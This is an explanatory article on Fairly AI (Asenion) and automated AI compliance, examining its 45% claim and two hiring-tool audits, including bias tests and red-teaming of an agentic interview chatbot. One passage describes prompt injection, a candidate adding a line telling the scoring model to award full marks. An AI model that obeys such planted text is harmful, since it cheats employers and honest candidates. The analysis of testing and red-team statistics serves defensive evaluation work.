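# Fion Lee-Madan and Fairly AI on automated AI compliance and assurance

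## Fion Lee-Madan, Fairly AI and the case for automated compliance

Fion Lee-Madan is a software executive and the technical co-founder of Fairly AI, a Canadian company that bought the Swedish firm anch.AI in 2025 and now trades as Asenion. The company sells software and services for AI compliance, which means making sure an AI system meets the laws, standards and internal policies that apply to it. Its products turn those rules into controls, test AI applications against them and keep the results as evidence. A control is a specific, checkable measure that reduces a risk or meets a requirement, such as a company rule that no model goes live without a bias test.

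AI assurance, the industry's term for its broader aim, means assessing an AI system and communicating, with evidence, whether people can trust it for its intended use. An audit is a narrower check against stated criteria, done by someone independent of the work being examined.

### The founders and the company

Lee-Madan started as a developer at the consultancy Sapient, which sent her to help train its first developers in India, according to The Early Career Podcast's *13+ prototypes and testing with early customers to a AI product* (2021). She then worked in technical and business roles at the software company ATG before and after Oracle bought it, and moved into late-stage investing, according to Finclusive's *Building Fair and Responsible AI Solutions* (2021). At the Founder Institute, a startup accelerator, she met David Van Bruwaene, who became Fairly AI's chief executive. Van Bruwaene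 had studied ethics and logic and had run an AI startup, ViSR, until another company bought it in 2018.

According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, Fairly AI traces its origins to a 2015 research project in philosophy, cognitive science and computer science, and its founders incorporated it in April 2020. Lee-Madan met her co-founder at the accelerator, so the project probably began without her. By 2023 she was chief operating officer, and the company had raised 2.2 million Canadian dollars, with Flying Fish Partners, an AI-focused fund, as lead investor.

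Fairly AI seems to have bought the Swedish firm anch.AI in 2025, though the month is unclear. The announcement, Benhamou Global Ventures' *Fairly AI acquires Anch.AI to launch Asenion*, is undated, but it describes anch.AI's risk-assessment method as nine years old and as having started in 2016. A May 2025 case study from the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that promotes AI testing, still gives the company's name as Fairly AI and uses "Asenion" for its testing framework. (The company's new name alludes to Isaac Asimov, author of the "three laws of robotics".) Benhamou Global Ventures is not a neutral source, since Tech.eu's *anch.AI* lists it among anch.AI's investors in January 2022.

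Anna Felländer, who came over with anch.AI, heads the European office. A press release from the EAIGG (2026), an AI ethics group in which she also has a leading role, describes her as a co-founder of Asenion. Lee-Madan's title has changed at least twice. The purchase announcement lists her as head of strategic partnerships, and the programme for ATxSG's *Tech Talk*, a session on AI testing at a Singapore technology conference, lists her as chief product officer.

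In late November 2026 the company was offering Asenion's *AI Compliance-in-a-Box* on Amazon's marketplace for business software. The package combines ready-made policies and controls with risk assessment, guidance and access to human compliance experts. The listed prices of one, two and three dollars a year are placeholders, since buyers negotiate the real price privately, and the listing had no customer reviews. The lack of reviews is weak evidence of how many customers Asenion has, but it leaves outsiders with little information beyond the company's own claims and two published case studies.

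### Lee-Madan's argument

Lee-Madan has made her case most fully in the 2023 interview with BetaKit for its report on the company's funding. "AI innovation is just outpacing risk and compliance," she said, and called the result "a ticking time bomb". She noted that various bodies had published more than 3,000 AI guideline principles since 2017. She also argued that the problem was getting worse because AI amplifies the biases in the historical data it learns from.

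Judging by Lee-Madan's figure of 3,000 principles, there is far more guidance than a development team can read, and most principles, such as "AI should be fair", are too general to act on. Somebody has to translate them into steps that a team can carry out and check. BetaKit does not report her making this argument, but it is the natural link between her complaint and her product, which the company says makes it easier to apply policies early in development and to keep applying them afterwards.

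She expected the objection that a compliance company is one more obstacle. "We are not here to stop or slow down innovation," she told BetaKit, and said the aim was to "help accelerate the safe adoption of AI". Hundreds of technology leaders had just signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their largest models for six months, and Canada's proposed AI law, Bill C-27, was stuck in Parliament. Where development outpaced compliance, Lee-Madan wanted to speed up compliance rather than slow development.

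"Accelerate the safe adoption" combines two claims, that more AI systems will go into use and that those systems will be safer than they would otherwise have been. A tool that approved every system would speed up adoption without making the systems any safer. So the argument depends on the quality of the tests, and on someone being willing to act when a system fails one.

Van Bruwaene made a different case to Douglas Blakey, the editor of *Retail Banker International*. He said he had mixed feelings about regulation, but that because of the profit motive banks would not give AI bias the same priority "unless there is a regulatory push". This is somewhat at odds with Lee-Madan's pitch. If compliance software reliably got products to market sooner, the profit motive would give banks a reason to buy it without a push. The most plausible reading seems to be that both are right, and that the benefit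 appears mainly once a regulator or a large customer demands proof.

A third statement comes from the Founder Institute page on the pair, which quotes one of the founders without saying which. The speaker describes a philosophy of considering "people, process and technology" together to produce an audit trail for lawyers and risk managers. The company went on to build something close to this.

### From a requirement to stored evidence

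Fairly AI's stated method is ordinary risk management applied to AI. *Fairly AI x Mind* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025), an account of a test on interview-scoring software, describes how the company makes a preliminary risk assessment, applies controls, and tests against those controls to measure the remaining risk.

One example is a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. The bank and its figures are invented, but Van Bruwaene recommended the two data checks in the interview with Blakey.

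1. The bank starts from a requirement: the law forbids it to discriminate by race.
2. It estimates the inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls apply. Its old loan records reflect past discrimination, a model trained on them may repeat the pattern, and a wrongful refusal can cost somebody a home. The bank rates the risk as high.
3. It adopts a control. Before each training run, staff must check that the data include enough people from every racial group, and that no other input, such as a postcode, is standing in for race.
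4. It sets a threshold, the pass mark for the check, preferably before anyone has seen a result. Say that each group must supply at least 1% of the records.
5. It runs the test. A script counts the records and finds that the smallest group supplies 1,000 out of 50,000, or 2%. The data pass. Had the bank set the threshold at 5%, the same data would have failed.
6. It judges the residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls. Several inputs that each track race only weakly may still reveal it in combination, so the finished model could discriminate even though the data passed. The bank can accept that risk, or add a further control, such as a test of the model's actual decisions.
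7. It stores the evidence: which version of the data and the test it used, the threshold, the result, and who approved the model. An auditor can then retrace the decision a year later.

Software is good at running the test and storing the evidence. It can count records after every change to the data, which no compliance officer would do by hand, and save each result automatically. It can also supply controls from a library, so customers do not have to invent their own.

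The library is more useful when a single control can serve several sets of rules, and the company's core framework, ISO/IEC 42001, helps with this. Published in 2023, it is the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and organisations can be certified against it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) explains that the standard requires, among other things, an AI risk assessment, an assessment of the system's impacts, and treatment of the risks. These correspond closely to the middle of the bank's list. The standards body BSI has drawn up a table that matches parts of the standard to the stages of an AI system's life and to the European Union's AI Act. BSI's *AI Governance and Assurance Webinar* (2026), for instance, pairs the standard's controls on data with Article 10 of the Act, on data governance,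 and its provision on verification with the Act's article on testing. If the software included such a table, the bank could file its record count once and use it towards both the standard and the Act. Someone would still have to check that evidence gathered for one provision is enough for the other, because matching two provisions does not make them equivalent.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard. It requires an organisation to have a sound process for deciding which risks to accept, but leaves the decision to the organisation, so it does not give the bank the 1% figure. In Fairly AI's 2025 test, one threshold came from an American legal rule of thumb and another from "risk tolerance", meaning how much error the people responsible were prepared to accept.

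Interpreting a vague duty takes the same kind of judgement. "Do not discriminate" might mean that the bank should approve equal shares of each group, treat applicants with the same finances alike, or have equally low error rates for each group. These can conflict, so a system can pass a test for one and fail a test for another. A language model can draft an interpretation, and the purchase announcement lists a model for compliance with the EU AI Act among Fairly AI's products. Such drafts will presumably keep improving, but the bank will still have to answer to a regulator for the interpretation it adopts.

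For this reason, the company's claim that automation "decreases subjectivity" is too strong. The claim appears in *Fairly AI*, the platform's entry in a catalogue of AI tools hosted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does not vet the entries. Automation makes judgement more consistent, because two analysts who run the same script with the same threshold get the same answer, while two analysts reading a policy document might not. But choosing the script and the threshold is still subjective, and if the choice is poor, the software repeats it across every model the bank owns. The stored record offers some protection because it lets an outsider see what was chosen.

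Singapore's experience also suggests that people will stay in the process for some time. Its media regulator and the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot in which specialist firms tested real AI applications. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. Asenion appears to agree, since its marketplace listing promises buyers "experts, not just software".

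### The 45% claim

In the purchase announcement, Lee-Madan said that with Asenion, companies can get "up to 45%" more AI models into production. A footnote gives the source as "Gartner study for GenAI governance", with no title or year. Gartner, a large research and advisory firm, has published several surveys on the subject, but none of those that look like possible sources measured the increase she described.

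The closest match for the number is a survey of 432 people in six countries that Gartner (2025) published in June. In organisations with high "AI maturity", 45% of leaders said that their AI projects stay in production for three years or more, compared with 20% in organisations with low maturity. This may not be the study Lee-Madan had in mind. If it is, the figure's meaning has changed, because the survey's 45% is a share of leaders reporting how long projects last, and the survey gives no percentage increase in the number of models. Gartner credited the result to robust governance and engineering practices and to choosing projects for their business value and technical feasibility, so the role of governance is hard to separate from that of the other factors.

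An earlier survey comes closer to counting models. Gartner (2024) classed 9% of organisations as mature in their use of AI, and reported that they deploy AI for many more uses and keep it in production longer. A later survey is more relevant to what Asenion sells. In November 2025 Gartner (2025) reported, from 360 respondents, that organisations that regularly audit and assess their AI systems are over three times more likely to get high value from generative AI. The headline, that assessments "triple the likelihood", is a causal claim that a survey of this kind cannot establish. Companies with more money and better engineers probably do more assessments and also get more out of AI, and a company whose AI is already paying off has more reason to assess it. The survey also did not compare users of Asenion's software with anyone else.

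The words "up to" weaken the claim further by limiting it to the best case. It would be true even if one customer had gone from 20 models to 29 and the others had gained nothing.

A gain of that size seems unlikely for most companies. Suppose a company proposes 100 models and gets 40 into production. A 45% rise would bring that to 58, and the extra 18 would have to come from the 60 that had failed. Compliance problems that software can fix would then have to explain at least 30% of the failures, which seems high. Projects also fail for reasons that faster paperwork can't fix. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*, for example, describes running costs that grow with the number of users and can end a project even when it works and its users like it.

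In some markets, compliance does hold up the sale or use of AI. Employers in New York City need a bias audit before they use certain automated hiring tools, and large customers often want evidence before they buy. impress.ai, a hiring-software company whose product Asenion tested for a 2026 case study, wrote in *Savos Featured in AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance Case Studies* (2026) that one reason it took part was that enterprise customers increasingly expect such scrutiny before they deploy AI in high-impact work. Having the evidence ready could well bring such a seller's deals forward by weeks or months, so Lee-Madan's argument is worth taking seriously for regulated uses such as hiring and lending. To attach a percentage to it, Asenion would have to show how many of its customers' models were waiting on compliance review before the customers bought its software, and how many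 were still waiting afterwards.

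## Testing an interview-scoring tool for bias: Mind Interview, 2025

Mind Interview is a Taiwanese start-up whose software helps employers screen job candidates. An employer chooses its top three interview questions, candidates answer them, and a language model scores the answers. The software shows the scores to hiring managers but not to candidates. Fairly AI tested the tool as part of the Singapore pilot. AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* describes the methods and pass marks but gives no measured results, so an outsider cannot tell whether the tool passed. The case is more useful as a detailed example of how a company turns a law into a test.

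### The four tests

| Test | What Fairly AI did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Gave invented candidates of different sexes and races the same answers, then compared their scores | Impact ratio of at least 80% |
| Privacy | Reviewed the three questions by hand and scanned the tool's summaries and explanations for information about age | A checklist based on US, UK and Canadian employment law |
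| Stress | Wrote deliberately good and bad answers to each question | Good answers score above the mean of all responses, bad answers below it |
| Benchmarking | Had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the same answers | Average gap between the two sets of scores within an "acceptable range" |

The privacy test covers age because the tool might collect it or infer it by accident. The bias test varies only sex and race, the characteristics in New York City's law, so it doesn't cover age. A tool could therefore give lower scores to everyone who mentions thirty years of experience, never mention age in its explanations, and pass both tests.

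The stress test is easy to pass. If the mean score is 60 out of 100, a tool that gives every good answer 61 and every bad answer 59 passes. Fairly AI also found it hard to define objectively good and bad answers across different types of question, and relied on human review to define them. Clear-cut answers are easy to score, but employers mostly need help choosing between several decent ones.

Fairly AI left security out of scope because the employer uses the algorithm internally and does not expose it to outsiders. This is a weak reason, because candidates are outsiders and they write the text that the model reads. A candidate could add a line telling the model to award full marks, which is called prompt injection. This may not work on Mind's tool, but Fairly AI could easily have checked with a few test answers.

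The pilot also left out the step that transcribes video or audio. If the transcription software makes more mistakes with some accents than with others, the model will more often score garbled answers from some groups. None of the four tests would detect this, because they all start from clean text.

### From Local Law 144 to a pass mark

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law makes the employer responsible, not the software vendor, but a vendor with customers in New York has good reason to prepare for these audits.

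The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. A manager who treats Mind's score as one minor consideration would probably fall outside the law. For tools that give scores, DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) prescribes this calculation:

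1. Find the median score of the whole sample.
2. For each group, find the scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above that median.
3. Divide each group's scoring rate by the rate of the highest-scoring group. The result is the impact ratio.

The auditor must do this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. An invented example with 1,000 candidates shows why the combination matters.

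| Group | Candidates | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men of group A | 250 | 145 | 58% | 1.00 |
| Men of group B | 250 | 125 | 50% | 0.86 |
| Women of group A | 250 | 125 | 50% | 0.86 |
| Women of group B | 250 | 105 | 42% | 0.72 |

Of the 500 men, 270 (54%) score above the median, compared with 230 (46%) of the 500 women. The ratio by sex is 46 divided by 54, or 0.85. Groups A and B have the same totals as men and women respectively, so the ratio by race is also 0.85. Both ratios are above the 80% threshold. But women in group B face both disadvantages, and their ratio to men in group A is only 0.72.

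Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so a ratio of 0.72 does not fail it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". The department's worked example, an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Local Law 144 would require an employer with that result to publish it, but not to stop using the tool. The employer would still have to obey other laws against discrimination.

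The 80% comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies will "generally" treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. Agencies can also act on smaller differences if these are both statistically and practically significant. In the invented example, for instance, the ratio of 0.85 between men and women clears the threshold, but if the tool treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap that large only a little more than 1% of the time.

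So Fairly AI built its control by taking the quantity to measure from New York's law and the threshold from the federal guidelines. The combination is sensible, but a company that reads "passed" in its compliance software could easily misunderstand the result. An employer does not break Local Law 144 by having a ratio of 0.79, nor does a ratio of 0.81 prove that it treats people fairly.

The federal threshold has also become less secure since the test. A June opinion from the Justice Department, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent, and so push them to take race into account. The opinion advises the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law.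 The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still face claims over unequal outcomes. By October the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Withdrawal would not end New York's audits, because the city wrote the formula into its own rules. A company could also keep 80% as an internal standard, though it could no longer cite a current federal guideline for it. But the city takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a federal form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish that report too, so the city may have to rewrite its definition of those categories. A library of controls would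 need to record the source of each part of a test, so that its users know which tests to revisit when a source changes.

### What identical answers can detect

Suppose two invented candidates give identical answers, and their profiles differ only in that one describes a man and the other a woman. If the woman's answer consistently scores lower over many runs, the tool must be responding to the candidate's stated sex, because the answers are identical. Real applicants cannot provide such a clean comparison because no two of them give the same answers.

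A name chosen to suggest a candidate's race may also suggest age or social class, so a tester could mistake an effect of class for an effect of race. Fairly AI listed this among its main difficulties and dealt with it by generating the candidate profiles at random under controlled conditions.

Invented candidates also solve the problem of small groups. In DCWP's "culture fit" example, only four applicants are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. Two of them score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.67; a third would have raised it to 1.00. A tester can instead create 250 such profiles, each with a known race and sex. Many employers do not collect this information from real applicants, and DCWP does not let auditors guess it.

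The test gives every invented candidate the same answer, so it would miss any bias triggered by differences in what real candidates say. One candidate might mention captaining a women's football team, another might explain a career break to raise children, and a third might make good points in imperfect English. A scoring model might mark any of them down without being told the candidate's sex or race.

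This may be a serious gap in Mind's case. AI Verify Foundation lists the tool's input as candidates' responses to the three questions, and does not mention a profile with a name, sex or race. If the model never receives such a profile in normal use, a test that varies the profile checks for a kind of bias that could hardly occur, and misses any bias in how the model scores the responses themselves. If the model does receive one, the test is much more informative, although it would be simpler to stop giving the model the profile.

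New York's formula also works poorly when the answers are identical. If 500 men and 500 women all give the same answer and the tool gives everyone 70, nobody scores above the median, so every scoring rate is zero and the ratio is undefined. If the tool instead gives every woman 71 and every man 70, the median is 70.5, and all the women but none of the men score above it. A one-point difference then gives men an impact ratio of zero, the worst possible result. A better design would use many answers of varying quality, assign each one to every group, and report the average gap in points alongside the ratio. The published account is not detailed enough to tell whether Fairly AI did this.

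The audit that New York law requires must use historical data from the tool's use. Test data are acceptable only when there are too few records for a statistically significant result, and the published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and how they were obtained. In DCWP's example, an employer with three years of sufficient records may not rely on test data. Fairly AI's method could therefore support an audit of a new tool, but probably not of one that has been in wide use for years.

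Historical data do include the football team, the career break and the imperfect English, but when one group scores lower, the ratio alone cannot show whether the tool is biased or that group's answers were weaker. An employer needs both kinds of test to learn whether there is a gap and why.

### Why agreement with another model is weak evidence

In the benchmarking test, Fairly AI measured the mean absolute deviation between Mind's scores and those of GPT-4o-mini, which is the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. For example, if Mind's tool scores three answers 80, 60 and 70, and GPT-4o-mini scores them 70, 60 and 50, the gaps are 10, 0 and 20, and the average is 10. The case study does not state the limit that Fairly AI set for this average. Mind does not use GPT-4o-mini in its product, so the test at least compares two separate systems.

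A small average gap shows that the two systems give similar scores, but both could be wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text, so both may well score long, confident, fluent answers highly. If such answers have little to do with being good at the job, the two systems will agree closely and both favor the wrong people. And if calibration with Mind's hiring materials made its tool more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, this test would record the improvement as deviation.

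The average can also hide bias. The mean absolute deviation would be five if Mind's tool scored every man five points higher than GPT-4o-mini did and every woman five points lower, but also if it missed by five points in either direction at random. Comparing the signed gaps by group would distinguish the two cases without more model runs.

In hiring, "validity" has an established meaning. Under the federal guidelines, which the Office of Legal Counsel quotes while attacking them, an employer can demonstrate it with data showing that a selection procedure predicts how people behave at work, that its content represents important parts of the job, or that it measures characteristics that matter for doing the job well. Agreement with another model shows none of these things. To show that Mind's scores predict performance, somebody would have to score a group of candidates, hire people with a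 range of scores, and check a year later whether the high scorers were doing better. That takes far longer than a pilot, which may be why testers compare models instead. The comparison is still useful for spotting changes that someone should look into, such as the gap doubling after an update.

### The World Privacy Forum's criticism

The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, has criticised the wider practice of building measures like these into software. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed AI governance tools, which range from questionnaires to testing software. They found that more than 38% of these tools mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that researchers had shown to be problematic. Their detailed examples are the four-fifths rule and two techniques for explaining a model's outputs, SHAP and LIME. The review focused on tools from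 governments and international bodies, and a tool could count towards the 38% just by mentioning one of the measures, so the figure is not a failure rate for companies like Fairly AI.

Kaye and Dixon object mainly to the use of the four-fifths rule out of context. Programmers have turned a rule of thumb from US employment law into code, and others apply the code outside hiring, outside the United States, or as the only test of fairness. Kaye and Dixon note that the EEOC's chair warned in 2023 against relying on the 80% threshold alone and described the rule as "a check". They also cite researchers who call it coarse because it ignores how good the candidates are, and lawyers who think it bad policy even for hiring software. In the legal scholarship, Raghavan and Kim make a similar complaint in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, which describes how computer scientists came to treat the ratio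 as a measure of compliance with discrimination law.

The most serious parts of this criticism don't apply to Fairly AI's test, which used the rule on a hiring tool, with a New York law in mind, as one of several checks. The test also covered sex and race in combination. This addresses what Kaye and Dixon call "fairness gerrymandering", where a system looks fair to each large group but treats a smaller group within them badly, like the women of group B above. The criticism applies better to how the test uses the rule. The guidelines compare the rates at which employers select real applicants, but Fairly AI applied their 80% threshold to scores for invented people who all gave the same answers, where the figure has no particular authority.

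The case study contains a partial defence, though it does not address Kaye and Dixon directly. AI Verify Foundation concedes that these tests cannot eliminate risk, and presents them as a baseline for comparing a company's system with its own past results and with off-the-shelf models. An imperfect measure can still be useful for that purpose if the company calculates it the same way each time. If Mind's ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.82 after an update, the tool would still pass, but the drop would be a good reason to investigate.

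## Testing a hiring agent for safety and bias: impress.ai, 2026

impress.ai sells its hiring software to governments and large employers. Its product Savos is "agentic", which means that the software plans and carries out steps by itself instead of waiting for an instruction each time. Asenion tested three of its features for a 2026 case study in the programme that followed the Singapore pilot.

| Feature | What it does | Main test |
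|---|---|---|
| Resume Scoring | Compares a candidate's skills, education and experience with the job description and scores the fit | Impact ratios |
| ScaleScreen | Interviews candidates by chat and chooses its own follow-up questions, with no human in the loop | Adversarial prompts |
| Talent Lens | Applies a recruiter's own instructions to resumes and interview transcripts, for example to rate soft skills or "cultural fit" | Impact ratios |

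ScaleScreen messages candidates directly, and nobody checks the messages first, so a recruiter can't step in if it invents a company policy, insults someone or reveals another applicant's details. Asenion therefore tried to provoke such failures. The other two features produce scores. A biased score can look reasonable by itself, and the bias shows up only when someone compares many scores across groups, so Asenion calculated the impact ratios that New York's law requires.

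This division is sensible, but it leaves gaps. ScaleScreen could ask some groups tougher follow-up questions than others, and Talent Lens may then score the transcripts. The case study describes no bias test of the questions. Asenion could have run one by sending matched candidates through the interview and comparing what ScaleScreen asked them. Each new instruction a recruiter gives Talent Lens also creates, in effect, a new scoring tool, so an employer can't infer much about the impact ratio for "rate cultural fit" from a good one for "rate this person's teamwork".

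### Synthetic resumes

impress.ai had little historical data, so Asenion used synthetic resumes, which describe invented people. It drew a sample from its library of 50,000, which it had generated from more than 30 attributes to cover over ten job categories and three skill levels.

These resumes differ in content, so they are more realistic than the identical answers in the Mind test. They also have an advantage over real applications: Asenion knows each candidate's skill level because it assigned it. A tester can therefore go beyond the impact ratio and check whether qualified people from each group have the same chance. This is one of the measures in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media regulator, IMDA.

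Suppose a tool recommends 40% of men and 40% of women, but it picks the most skilled men and chooses the women at random. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet most of the skilled women are not recommended. Asenion could have used its skill levels to check for this, but the case study mentions only impact ratios.

Asenion also created a set of resumes that matched the make-up of Singapore's population to find out who the tool would affect in practice and by how much. If a tool marks down two groups equally, and one makes up 15% of the population and the other 3%, about five times as many people in the larger group will lose out.

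Matching the sample to the population makes it harder to detect bias against small groups. In a sample of 1,000, a group with a 3% share has only 30 resumes. If the tool places half of a large group above the median and treats the small group no differently, the small group's ratio will still fall below 80% about one time in ten by chance. IMDA advises testers to include enough cases from every group, with both good and bad outcomes in each. A tester could look for bias in a balanced sample and then use population shares to estimate how many people it affects, but a country's population is only a rough guide to who applies for a particular job.

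### From a list of risks to a pass or fail

The safety tests followed the same general path as the bank example earlier, with a language model doing some of the judging.

1. impress.ai and Asenion chose the risks. For ScaleScreen these were false statements, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts.
2. Asenion's software sorted the test cases into risk categories that it had already matched to laws and standards, such as the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001.
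3. The software sent prompts to ScaleScreen. Some came from a fixed library, and the software generated others to suit the interview and the policies that applied to it. Some tests used a single message and others a whole conversation.
4. A second language model judged each test as a pass, a fail or inconclusive.
5. People reviewed the judge's verdicts and could override them.
6. The software calculated pass rates and compared them with thresholds based on regulation and on how much risk impress.ai would accept.

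The hard gate, which Asenion took from the Starter Kit, is stricter than an ordinary threshold. IMDA recommends it for severe or irreversible harms, where even rare failures are unacceptable. One of IMDA's examples is Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. By default, Litmus requires 95% of responses to be safe, but a single failure on a high-stakes topic calls for investigation whatever the overall score. Asenion applied the hard gate by rating a whole risk category as high risk after one successful attack.

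The case study also recommends a hard gate for bias, but it doesn't explain what would count as a single failure. A data leak is one event, while an impact ratio summarises many scores. If any ratio below 80% triggers the gate, a fair tool will sometimes fail by chance because a group is small. If only a statistically significant gap triggers it, a biased tool may pass because the group is too small for the gap to reach significance. Asenion would need to set a minimum group size and a rule for chance results before the test.

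### The 1% ceiling and the two-point margin

The case study cites two statistical standards that serve different purposes, both at 95% confidence. One is a failure rate of at most 1%, and the other is a margin of error of plus or minus 2 percentage points.

The 1% ceiling suits a hard gate, and 299 tests without a failure support 95% confidence that ScaleScreen's failure rate is at most 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, ScaleScreen would have a 0.99 chance of passing each test, so its chance of passing 299 independent tests in a row would be 0.99 to the power 299, or just under 0.05. With a higher failure rate, the chance would be even smaller.

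Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives a rough ceiling on the failure rate. Fifty clean tests give a ceiling of about 6%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%. IMDA suggests 100 to 200 prompts for a wide topic, which would support a ceiling of 1.5% at best, so Asenion set itself a more demanding standard.

The two-point margin suits an overall pass rate, where some failures are expected and the tester wants to know how many. The usual formula for the number of tests is:

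n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.02²

Here p is the true failure rate, 0.02 is the margin, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The worst case is p = 0.5, which requires about 2,401 tests. If the tester can safely assume a failure rate near 5%, about 457 tests are enough.

A system can meet one standard and miss the other. Two failures in 2,401 tests would put the failure rate well below 1%, but either one would be enough to fail the hard gate. If the measured failure rate is 1% with a two-point margin of error, the true rate could be 3%, so the margin cannot replace the ceiling.

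The case study does not give the number of tests for Savos or match each standard to a feature. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which reviews how AI developers report results at or near zero, argues that readers can interpret a count only if they also know how the testers chose the cases, what behaviour they were looking for and what error they would accept.

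Running several tests also weakens the 1% ceiling. If ScaleScreen's true failure rate were 1% in all four risk categories, at least one category would have about an 18% chance of a clean run by luck. Retesting raises the odds further, and IMDA advises developers to fix hard-gate failures and test again until the system passes. If each fix corrects only the prompt that failed and the overall rate stays at 1%, ten attempts with fresh prompts give about a 40% chance of a clean run. Readers therefore need to know how many runs came before the clean one.

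### Dependent and unrepresentative prompts

The figure of 299 assumes that the tests are independent, but prompt libraries often contain many variations on the same idea. If ScaleScreen handles one variation well, it will probably handle the others, so ten variations provide less evidence than ten unrelated prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 299 tests count as about 157 independent ones and the ceiling rises from 1% to 1.9%. The correction is approximate, but this kind of dependence always makes a clean run weaker evidence.

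If a tester sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one test because they all belong to a single attempt. Asenion used adaptive conversations of this kind, so to meet the standard it would need 299 attempts, each starting afresh, rather than 299 messages.

The test prompts must also resemble the messages the system will receive in use. Passing the tests in English is little evidence that the system will behave well in Mandarin interviews. Kaur found that prompts in two widely used safety test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to real users' messages. Those messages came from ordinary users, and real attackers' messages may be more similar to the test prompts.

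The 1% rate with good prompts comes from tests, so an employer cannot read it as the share of interviews that will go wrong. That share may be much lower, because most candidates will never attack the interviewer. But a determined attacker can keep trying, and if each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

A clean run could also mean the attacks were weak. Kaur recommends trying the same procedure on a model known to have the fault. Asenion could have removed the safeguards from a test copy of ScaleScreen and counted how often the attack prompts caused a failure. If they rarely did, a clean result on the real product would mean little.

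Language models can also answer the same prompt differently each time. In an experiment on a small open model, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the label from a single run differed from the majority label of 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts. Running each prompt several times would catch more of these unstable cases, but it would not replace testing new prompts.

### How far to trust the judge

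Using a language model to grade replies, known as LLM-as-a-judge, saves people from reading all of them. The judge can make two kinds of error, which damage the result differently.

If the grader passes bad replies, the 1% ceiling is too low. For example, if it misses 30% of failures, a true failure rate of 1% would appear as 0.7%, and Asenion would need 427 clean tests instead of 299 to rule out that 1% rate.

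If the judge wrongly fails just 1% of good replies, a perfect interviewer has a 95% chance of at least one failure in 299 tests, which makes the hard gate almost impossible to pass.

Human review handles these false alarms well because a single failure has serious consequences, so somebody will want to check it. Missed failures are harder to find among hundreds of passes. The case study doesn't include the number of passes that people reviewed. If they mostly checked reported failures, their corrections would have made Savos look better without catching the failures the judge had missed.

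An overall pass rate can be corrected for both errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge that passes 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. If 95% of a system's replies are good, this judge will pass about 87% of the total, so the system will appear to miss a 95% threshold that it actually meets. Subtracting 30 from 87 and dividing the result by the difference between 90 and 30 gives 57/60, which is the true figure of 95%.

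The two error rates have to come from replies that people have also graded. In one example, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 such replies to get a range narrower than ten percentage points. A range of that width may be enough for a rough pass rate, but it is much too wide to support a claim about 1%.

Adversarial tests seem to be especially hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance on such tests. It also found that collecting several flagged replies was more reliable than relying on one. Newer judges may well do better, but testers still have to measure that for the judge and system they use. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) similarly concluded that LLM judges are necessary but need careful design and human calibration. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge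 Estimation* (2026) recommends that reports state the judge's error rates, the size of the human-graded sample and whether the results have been corrected, none of which the Savos case study includes.

### Stopping at the first failure

Asenion stopped testing a risk category as soon as one attack succeeded. Stopping early saves time, and one confirmed failure is enough to fail a hard gate, but this method doesn't give a useful failure rate. If the first failure comes on the fortieth independent test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06% to 9%, so impress.ai would not know whether the fault was rare or common.

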